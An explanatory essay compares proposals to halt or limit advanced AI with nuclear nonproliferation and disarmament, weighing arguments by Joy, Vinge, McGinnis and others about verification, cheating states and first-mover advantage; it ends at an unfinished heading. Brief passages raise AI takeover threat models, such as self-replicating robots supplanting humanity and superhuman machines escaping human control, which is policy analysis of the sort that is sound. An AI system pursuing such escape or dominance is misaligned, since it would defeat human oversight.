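# AI relinquishment and nuclear disarmament: the comparison, and the argument that first-mover advantage defeats both

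## Nuclear nonproliferation, disarmament and the proposal to give up AI

AI relinquishment is the proposal that people should not build artificial intelligence beyond some point of danger, or should stop if they have already begun. The term comes from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 urged the world to give up several technologies, including intelligent machines. Writers on AI often compare relinquishment with nuclear disarmament, in which states give up their nuclear weapons and which has a much longer record, but they draw different lessons from it. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that an agreement to give up advanced AI would meet the same obstacles as disarmament, while others take the small number of nuclear-armed states as a sign that restraint is possible. Part of this disagreement is about words, because "nuclear restraint" covers several policies with very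 different records and "AI nonproliferation" covers several proposals.

### Why the bomb is hard to make

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction where each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The usual fissile materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and both have to be produced. Friederike Frieß and three colleagues describe how states make them in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

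Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel containing up to 5 per cent uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats uranium as directly usable in a weapon at 20 per cent or more, and designers who want a small bomb usually use uranium enriched above 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

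Civil and military nuclear programs have most of their steps in common. Any state that runs a reactor or an enrichment plant has some ability to make bomb material, and civil plants can have far more capacity than military ones. The civilian plant at Almelo in the Netherlands can perform 5.1 million units of enrichment work a year, compared with 30,000 to 45,000 at Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta.

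Knowledge of bomb design was a weaker barrier. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, wrote in a 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine that this knowledge did not stay secret for long, and that even countries of modest means, such as North Korea and Pakistan, could build a weapon if they were determined enough. The limiting factor was fissile material, so international controls cover the material and the plants that make it.

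### The bargain of 1968

The main agreement in this field, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, dates from 1 July 1968. Its text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. China was the last of them to test, in 1964, according to a booklet from the US Department of Energy (2021). Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

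Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to build or acquire them under Article II, and accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material under Article III. Article IV protects every party's right to civil nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchange equipment and scientific information for peaceful uses. Under Article VI, every party, not only the five, promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. This duty to negotiate has no deadline and sets no limit on warheads.

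In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), its director, Karim Haggag, uses the term "grand bargain" for the exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which other states forgo nuclear forces if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. He thinks the bargain is working badly. In May 2026 the treaty's parties ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document.

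The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to universal, with 191 signatories by Robichaud's count, though France and China stayed out in the early years. In 1995 the parties made it permanent. Any party may still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

The IAEA checks whether states keep these promises through a system called safeguards. It says safeguards are meant to deter through early detection, since a government that expects inspectors to notice missing material soon has less reason to divert it. States report what nuclear material they hold, and inspectors check the reports by visiting sites and measuring the material. Inspectors also check the design of facilities and install seals and monitoring equipment. For 2014, the IAEA (2015) counted more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, almost a million entries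 in states' accounts and over 23,000 seals. The workload has grown since, and *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists budget constraints among the agency's difficulties.

These inspectors have little to do with disarmament. They apply full safeguards to the states that promised to stay unarmed. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five nuclear-weapon states they work under voluntary agreements and only in selected facilities. In India, Israel and Pakistan, they check only the items those governments have agreed to submit.

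### Nine armed states, and three policies towards them

Four countries outside the recognised five now have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 are these:

| State | Standing under the NPT | Warheads in military stockpile | All warheads, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
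| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 | 620 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 | 225 |
| India | Never joined | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal | 60 | 60 |

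The figures for Israel and North Korea are especially uncertain, because Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and little reliable information comes out of North Korea.

Nonproliferation means stopping nuclear weapons from spreading to states that lack them, which is the main purpose of the NPT. Arms control means limiting the number, type or deployment of weapons that their owners intend to keep. The New START treaty of 2010 limited American and Russian strategic forces until it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Disarmament means giving the weapons up, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

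Nonproliferation and disarmament have quite different records. Robichaud, in Asterisk, credits governments with limiting the "horizontal" spread of nuclear weapons from state to state, but finds them less successful against "vertical" growth in existing arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. The world total has fallen a long way since then, but Kristensen and Korda attribute the continuing fall entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026. People who disagree about whether nuclear restraint has worked can therefore both be right if they have different policies in mind.

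### Joy's proposal

Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and a designer of microprocessors and of the Berkeley version of Unix, and he took care to explain that he was not an enemy of technology.

Joy feared that someone might release a genetically engineered plague, by accident or on purpose. He used "nanotechnology" to mean building things molecule by molecule with tiny machines called assemblers, and he feared that assemblers able to copy themselves would spread unchecked and destroy the living world. He discussed AI as part of robotics. He expected that by 2030 engineers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, which would make an intelligent robot possible. He thought it would then be only a small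 step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He had been reading the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humanity's prospects against superior robots to those of South America's marsupials after the northern mammals arrived.

Joy argued that self-replication set these technologies apart from the bomb. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. He also worried about who could get access to them. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and the weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely held information. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and these would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. A small group with the right knowledge might be able to use them for destruction, which Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

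Joy considered other proposals before he settled on relinquishment. Some people proposed leaving the Earth, which would abandon most of its inhabitants and might not escape the problem. Others proposed defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought such a system could attack the biosphere itself. By relinquishment he meant holding back any technology that is too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than the NPT, whose parties promise to exchange nuclear science for peaceful purposes. It is also vague, because Joy did not say which lines of research should stop or at what point a computer becomes too capable.

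Joy's model for relinquishment was biological weapons. The United States had abandoned their development unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, it reasoned that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue nations or terrorist groups could then easily duplicate them. The conventions of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons followed. Joy treated the history of nuclear weapons mostly as a warning. In 1946 an American report proposed that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency, which Joy counted as a form of relinquishment. A plan based on the report reached the United Nations that June, but the members never adopted it.

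He expected verification, the checking that parties keep an agreement, to be difficult but not impossible. He argued that it gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, and that his three technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, as nuclear technology more or less had. He therefore wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. The comparison is odd, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Companies would have to open up proprietary work, so he suggested new protections for intellectual property. He also foresaw strong resistance over lost privacy.

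Under the last part of the scheme, scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and would blow the whistle on violations even at great personal sacrifice. Joy thought this would answer an appeal by Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the wartime bomb project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy himself accepted a similar duty to stop writing more reliable software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous.

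### What "AI nonproliferation" means now

Joy wrote before the present kind of AI existed, and the current proposals depend on some features of how it works. An AI model today is largely a huge set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust gradually as they process training data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in numbers of specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the finished model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose published weights let outsiders run and alter them. Most of the policy argument concerns frontier models, the most capable of their time. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

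Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Robichaud, in Asterisk, judged it AI's most likely limiting factor, since training a leading model in 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars and required clusters of machines that an outsider could locate. In this respect AI has turned out more like the bomb than Joy expected. Model weights fit his fears better, because copying them takes only storage, while each new warhead needs more plutonium or uranium.

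People use "AI nonproliferation" for at least three policies. The narrowest is to keep powerful models and the chips that train them away from dangerous actors, such as terrorist groups or hostile governments. It relies on export controls on chips, protecting weights against theft, and withholding the weights of the most dangerous models from publication. The leading developers and their governments may keep building whatever they like. This is nonproliferation in the nuclear sense and, like Articles I and II of the NPT, it separates those who already have the technology from those who are not supposed to get it.

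A second policy would cap how capable anyone's systems may become, including the leaders'. The cap might be an amount of training compute or a result on tests of dangerous abilities. This is closest to nuclear arms control, because the parties keep what they have and accept a ceiling. A third policy would halt frontier development altogether, for a fixed period or until some safety condition is met. This is relinquishment in Joy's sense, confined to AI. It has a limited resemblance to disarmament, with which it is often compared, in that the leaders would give up the most. However, a halt would stop new systems from being built and could leave existing models in use, whereas a disarming state destroys weapons it already has.

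The same institution could serve any of the three. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Such an agency might track chips to keep them from a few governments, check that every developer stays under a ceiling, or confirm that training has stopped everywhere. The IAEA already does the first kind of work. To do either of the others, an AI agency's inspectors would need a kind of access to the leading powers that the NPT has never required the five nuclear-weapon states to grant.

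## The case that restraint cannot hold

At a NASA symposium in March 1993, before Joy proposed that the world give up AI, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that it could not. He called the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) allowed that this might prove impossible. If it was possible, he thought, it would happen even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that the competitive advantage of every advance in automation, whether economic, military or even artistic, is so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

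Vinge expected restraint to fail even if its advocates convinced governments that the danger was real, as they usually try to do. His reasoning applies to each step in AI development separately. A government deciding whether to allow a better targeting system or better factory software can see what it would gain now, while the danger is many steps away and no single step adds much to it. Vinge also thought that computer networks and better links between people and machines could lead to superhuman intelligence, mostly without their developers recognising it, so a ban on AI alone would miss them.

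Vinge expected competition to defeat milder measures too, such as building rules into a superhuman machine. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that people competing with each other would favour the more dangerous machine.

Vinge's argument has a gap, because "someone else" can get the technology first only if they have not banned it too. He imagined all governments being afraid at once, but he did not ask what would happen if that fear led them to agree on a ban and check on each other.

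### The replies to Joy

Joy's critics included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who shared many of his fears and had helped bring them to his attention. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also thought a ban on a broad field would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Nanotechnology, for example, grew out of a trend towards smaller components across industry, and many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons, so a government could not stop it by cancelling a single program.

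Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He approved of a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He said that he and Joy disagreed about how broad a ban could be and still work.

The philosopher Max More was less accommodating in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute was transhumanist, meaning it favoured using technology to overcome human biological limits. More thought that even fine-grained relinquishment would bind only the willing, because less cautious developers would refuse it. He wrote that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament," and believed a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the rest with the technology. He argued that open societies should speed up instead, because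 only the most advanced knowledge could defend them.

More cited nuclear weapons as a precedent because the world had failed to stop their spread, even though they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect. This precedent supports only part of his case. Four states outside the recognised five have nuclear weapons, which is enough to refute Joy's hope that the whole species might agree. But most states have not acquired them, and a few exceptions do not show that a partial ban does more harm than no ban.

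Kurzweil returned to the argument in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He declined to sign it. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) wrote that the letter's criterion was too vague to be practical and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not.

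### McGinnis's five premises

McGinnis tried to close the gap that Vinge had left, by explaining why a joint ban would fail as well. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, a short essay in a law review, treated relinquishment as a lawyer would. Somebody has to turn it into specific prohibitions and then enforce them. His case against it has five premises:

1. A state that gives up AI alone hands the technology to worse holders.
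2. Only a global agreement would therefore do.
3. Hold-out states such as Iran and North Korea will not give up such a source of strength and prestige.
4. Cheating on AI is harder to detect than cheating on the bomb, because AI research "can be done in a garage".
5. The military and commercial payoff tempts every party to defect.

He concluded that verifying a global treaty was "a nonstarter".

The first premise combines a prediction with a judgement about who ought to hold power. McGinnis regarded the United States as the power that keeps the peace, and thought that its withdrawal from AI would give what he called rogue nations more reason to develop it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals, explains why. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields.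 If AGI would give the first country to develop it an immense advantage, then limits on research in one country could make others work faster. A Chinese official could make McGinnis's argument with the two countries swapped, and if both governments believe it, neither will stop first.

McGinnis compared relinquishment with nuclear disarmament, but the two states in premise 3 are examples of nonproliferation. Iran had no nuclear weapons to give up. For AI, the leading developers and their governments would have the most to give up. Premise 3 does not cover them, so McGinnis needs premise 5.

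For premise 4, McGinnis compared the two technologies. A nuclear bomb relies on few technologies, while many routes might lead to advanced AI and researchers would probably discover more. Few groups other than states have the infrastructure and money to build a bomb, but institutions no richer than colleges were doing AI research. McGinnis thought international institutions could not verify a ban on nuclear weapons, so he had little hope for a ban on AI. He doubted that a government could enforce one even on its own residents. He limited this claim to "current levels of technology", which have since changed. Training a leading model now takes large clusters of chips. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already remarked that the most advanced research tends to need major investments, which fairly ordinary surveillance might detect.

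Premise 5 comes from McGinnis's attack on the oath that Joy wanted scientists to take. He argued that many scientists would refuse it because they did not believe Joy's forecasts. Governments that needed better computing for defence would not let their scientists keep it, and private industry would pay others to break it. Even a willing scientist would struggle to keep it, because nobody can predict which discoveries will lead to powerful AI. McGinnis added that AI has lucrative uses in many more areas than nuclear research does. Under the nuclear bargain, a state that renounces the bomb may keep its reactors, whereas a state that renounced advanced AI would lose much of the civilian benefit along with the weapon.

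Premise 4 matters more than premises 3 and 5, because both depend on it. A hold-out state endangers an AI agreement only if it can build the technology by itself, and a poor and isolated state can do that only if the technology is cheap. The temptation to defect matters most when a defector can expect to go unnoticed. If advanced AI needed large and visible facilities, the whole argument would be much weaker.

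Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed with McGinnis about relinquishment, and knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered two candidates, China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's of firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that neither had lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They also cited the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author, who worried that governments might act only after some startling achievement, an "AGI Sputnik". Full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

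But Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general, because governments had brought many technologies under international rules and because an AGI arms race was among the worst outcomes they could imagine. McGinnis opposed heavy regulation as well as relinquishment, but his premises are less convincing against rules that preserve most of the payoff from developing AI.

### A rival that signs and cheats

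In a more recent version of the argument, the dangerous party signs the treaty instead of refusing to join, as McGinnis's hold-outs do. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international controls on AI for two reasons. Beijing "intends to cheat", and China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from a slowdown that only other countries observed. They expect a treaty to bind the two sides unequally, because courts in the United States and its allies enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed the rules.

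Their evidence about China's intentions is indirect. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty, and Soviet violations of nuclear arms control, but no AI agreement. The German case also supports a different lesson. By their own account, the other parties knew Germany was cheating but lacked the political will to respond, a problem better detection would not have solved.

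Dodge and Hochberg also give premise 4 a new basis. A garage is hard to find because it is small. Data centres are large, but an inspector standing inside one might learn little about what its machines were doing. They note that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". In their view it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. This version can survive the rise in training costs that undermines the garage. (It comes from a section that, according to the authors, the AI model Claude largely wrote and they edited.)

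That example concerns the use of a finished model, but an agreement might limit training instead. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are no easier to inspect or cap. Yet they want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and access to cloud computing, which requires knowing where the chips go. They concede that enforcement is currently leaky. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Denial may still be easier than a treaty, since exporters can stop a chip before it leaves friendly territory, while treaty inspectors would have to work inside China. But a government that could trace chips well enough to deny them to China would have part of what it needed for a treaty.

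### Whether a rival's success could provoke war

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist James Miller's *Singularity rising* (2012) argued that the mere possibility of a rival being close to AGI could trigger a nuclear war before anyone built it. A government that was losing the race might value being first so highly that it would launch a first strike, even if retaliation killed most of its own population. Every government would have reason to sign a treaty to avoid this, but Miller thought most would break the treaty because a secret AGI program would be so easy to run. He also expected companies to take more risks as the number of developers grew, since each could reason that somebody else would take the risk first.

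Miller's war can start only if a government is alarmed by a rival's program that it cannot observe, which is possible if suspicion is enough to alarm it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers. She thinks the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when the state of the technology is ambiguous and governments are more likely to miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could make relations between states more stable, which puts her close to More on policy.

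In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon questions how much a state would gain by winning the race to AGI. He argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which nuclear powers can destroy each other. If he is right, a state that lost the race could still deter the winner and would have far less reason to start a suicidal war.

### Two meanings of first-mover advantage

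Miller and Vinge both appeal to the advantage of being first, but they mean different things by it. Vinge claims that each advance brings a small advantage. A company with slightly better software wins some customers and an army with slightly better drones hits more targets, so nobody stops, even if nobody ever wins outright. Miller's first strike makes sense only if whoever arrives first gains a decisive lead, one so large that rivals can never catch up or resist.

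Vinge could hardly have meant the second claim. He thought a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, so the government that built one would have no lasting advantage.

ChinaTalk's *AI Race* describes a competition with no clear endpoint, in which even very short-term differences in capability threaten competitors with long-term consequences. Both can be true only if small leads grow. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, gave a reason they might. A machine better than people at designing machines could design still better ones, and a lead of a few months might then widen until nobody could close it. Without some process like this, rivals a year behind will have the same technology a year later. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen grants that the United States would probably beat China to AGI by a year or two, but asks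 supporters of a race what good that does if the United States then stands by while China catches up.

How strict an agreement must be depends on whether being first brings a small advantage or a permanent one. If each advance brings a small advantage, an agreement could survive some cheating while inspectors looked for it, though every new improvement would renew the temptation to cheat. If the first to arrive wins permanently, one hidden project could decide the outcome, so an agreement would need almost perfect detection. Governments would then have more reason to accept intrusive inspections, since each could lose everything if another cheated. Evidence for one kind of advantage also does little to support the other. A company may refuse to slow down because it fears losing customers, but that is no reason to expect a permanent winner.

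### Secrecy and a lasting lead

Premise 4 is hard to reconcile with a decisive lead. If a small group can build advanced AI cheaply and in secret, other groups can too, so the first group's lead will be short. If others can't follow because the work takes scarce chips and enormous sums, the project will be hard to hide.

Copying shortens the lead further. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even if the first AGIs were expensive to develop, they could be cheap to copy and could spread quickly. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. Its training reportedly cost under $6 million, and they believe its makers almost certainly used the outputs of Western models. Within days or weeks, companies including Microsoft and Nvidia had added it to their own products. On this account, a follower closed much of the United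 States' lead for very little money.

DeepSeek could learn from Western models only while outsiders had access to them. A state that kept its best system secret would not help its rivals in the same way, but it would also lose the income from selling access, and the commercial payoff is half of what tempts the parties in premise 5.

A cheap, secret project could still conceivably win permanently. Its system might improve itself so quickly that copies of the original would come too late, its owners might use a short lead to sabotage everyone else, or the crucial idea might be easy to use but very hard to find. McGinnis's premises include none of these claims, and each needs its own evidence.

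I think a pessimist about restraint would do better to drop the claim that the first mover gains a decisive lead and defend Vinge's version, which is compatible with technology that is cheap, secret and easy to copy. Even a temporary advantage can be tempting enough to defeat restraint. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg judge that this delayed the spread of the ability but did not contain it. An intelligence agency that had such a model a year before its rivals could do a great deal in that time.

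### McGinnis's alternative

McGinnis wanted the American government to fund "friendly AI", meaning systems with humanlike abilities that would not decide on their own to harm people. He thought this was realistic because animals' drive to put their own welfare first came from evolution, and machines need not have it. He considered a machine indifferent to human welfare the greater danger, but he expected programmers to be able to correct that by making it weigh human values. Because officials did not know enough to write detailed requirements or define a goal for a prize, he proposed research grants modeled on those of the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose the projects, and the program would start small and expand if it worked.

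Friendly AI could protect people from other kinds of AI only by staying ahead of them. McGinnis wrote that friendly systems could help prevent the dangers if they kept "a head start in calculating power", and he hoped public money would give them the momentum to beat less friendly versions. But by premise 4, the less friendly work could be going on unseen in any number of places, and by premise 5, companies and armies would be paying for it. A modest grant program would have to stay ahead of them all. If Vinge was right that effective safeguards make a machine less able, the friendly systems would also be at a disadvantage.

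A rich state might keep its lead without a decisive victory by outspending everyone else year after year. That works only if money and scale determine who leads, in which case small projects can't compete and the serious competitors are large projects that inspectors have some chance of finding. Dodge and Hochberg openly rely on scale. They want the United States to stay ahead by moving as fast as possible and controlling chips and the tools that make them. Citing independent estimates, they put the half-life of this control at five to ten years, and the longer figure assumes that governments enforce it properly.

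## The case that restraint can be agreed and kept

Advocates of restraint argue that the history of nuclear weapons shows the world can hold back a dangerous technology. They point out that nine states have nuclear weapons today, considerably fewer than officials expected in the 1960s. Max More drew the opposite lesson, taking the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that such restraint is impossible.

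### What officials expected in 1963

President John F. Kennedy gave the best-known forecast of nuclear proliferation in March 1963, after a reporter asked him about the deadlocked talks on a nuclear test ban (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*). He also predicted 15 or 20 by 1975 (Realtime 1960s).

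Robichaud, in Asterisk, traces the warning to a secret study that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell, perhaps by a factor of two to five.

Four of the eight countries McNamara listed built nuclear weapons, though two did so later than he expected. China tested in 1964, Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, India exploded a device in 1974, and South Africa made six warheads that it later dismantled. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any, while Pakistan and North Korea, which he had not listed, did. The forecast failed mainly because the larger wave of proliferation he expected afterwards never came.

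Such forecasts rested on the assumption that any country able to build the bomb would build it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that so far no country with the physical ability had resisted the temptation. Vinge makes the same kind of claim about automation. But Healey was generalising from a handful of cases. By Robichaud's count, about two dozen countries now keep some ability to make nuclear weapons as a hedge without having made them.

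Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. In 1949 an American intelligence report gave 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one within months. This history is a reason to distrust confident predictions about how technology spreads, including reassuring ones.

Kennedy's numbers also described what might happen "unless we are successful", and the limited test ban treaty followed later that year. In the 1960s, the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation likewise thought a major effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because the danger gave all countries a common interest in stopping it. It warned that other states were unlikely to go without these weapons indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for more than twenty years, but most other states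 still did not acquire nuclear weapons.

### Why so few states built the bomb

Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them. The United States and the Soviet Union reduced the benefits by protecting allies that went without. Exporters made weapons harder to build by drawing up a "trigger list" in 1974 of items that a country could import only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or military attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

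He suspects that a norm against acquiring the bomb mattered even more. It grew out of horror at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and regional treaties helped sustain it. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty making their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. This let each country show its neighbours that it was not building a bomb, which gave them less reason to start building one.

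Verification contributed less than one might expect. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, and he thinks a careful, patient cheat would probably succeed even now. Inspectors start from what a state has declared. In the 1990s, the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons program.

Nonproliferation has held fairly well with patchy inspections, because most states did not want to cheat. This counts against McGinnis's view that a ban was hopeless unless inspectors could verify it. But the states that held back were mostly weaker ones, and many relied on the protection of a superpower that kept its own arsenal. Nobody could offer the United States or China similar protection if they gave up advanced AI.

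Robichaud points out that it took three decades, and alarms such as India's test and the discovery in Iraq, to turn a weak treaty into a stronger system. He therefore advises people worried about AI not to despair if the first rules are feeble. He accepts that the norm will be harder to establish for AI, which has wide civilian uses and promises enormous benefits.

### Biological weapons

The nuclear-armed states did give up another class of weapon. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the American renunciation of biological weapons, which Joy took as his model. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but broke it with a secret weapons program.

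Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, explain why the major powers found the Biological Weapons Convention easy to sign. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better substitute. British analysts thought biological weapons would add negligible deterrence beyond that of the hydrogen bomb. A ban also widened the gap between the major powers and poorer states, which might have wanted a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The convention has no inspectorate because the signatories did not think verification was possible. They signed anyway because a violation would not have critically threatened their security.

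Optimists can fairly cite the American decision. The United States, a leading power, stopped first out of calculation rather than trust in Moscow, and a treaty followed. McGinnis warns that a state which stops alone only helps worse actors, but that concern did not deter the United States.

A pessimist can point to the Soviet program, the kind of deception Dodge and Hochberg fear from China. The United States could risk being deceived because it still had nuclear weapons. A government might likewise give up some kinds of AI if older weapons would do the job nearly as well. It would be much more reluctant if it thought AI would improve everything else in its arsenal.

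### NPT+

Emery-Xu and colleagues use this history to ask which kind of AI agreement the major powers might accept. One candidate is "NPT+", in which a small club of powers keeps the technology and prevents its spread to others. The members agree on norms for its use and compensate the countries outside, as the NPT does with help on civil nuclear energy. For AI, the compensation could be access to models that stay on their owners' machines, so outsiders can use a model without getting its weights.

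They argue that nonproliferation is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. Major powers will support it because it protects their position, and they can monitor what crosses borders without opening their own laboratories to inspectors. Cheating also does less damage, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. Some versions need little consent. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China largely on its own, by exploiting other companies' dependence on American design software.

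They found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful weapon for which they had no substitute. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, but the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look viable. This reasoning risks hindsight, because when the major powers keep a treaty, a critic can usually find a reason why the weapon was not worth having.

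Several things could weaken a nonproliferation regime for AI. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it, so models may spread easily beyond the club. If ordinary economies come to depend on the same chips that train dangerous systems, other countries will not tolerate being denied them. Suppliers also want to sell. After the Cold War, the strict Western export controls of the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. A country that gets only a few chips may also respond by taking more risks with the systems it can build.

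Emery-Xu and colleagues also ask whether the members of the club would have a reason to stop racing each other. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, another warhead added little, and they could agree to limit their arsenals. AI may follow the same pattern if developers learn to control some class of systems and riskier ones offer only modest gains. If a more dangerous system always brings a worthwhile advantage, a smaller club would mean fewer countries taking the risk, but those countries would keep taking it.

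For that case they consider verified limits on everyone, or an international monopoly in which one body controls the most advanced AI. They think it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible. Their precedent is therefore most useful for keeping AI from those who don't yet have it, whereas McGinnis was arguing against an agreement under which those in the lead would stop too.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

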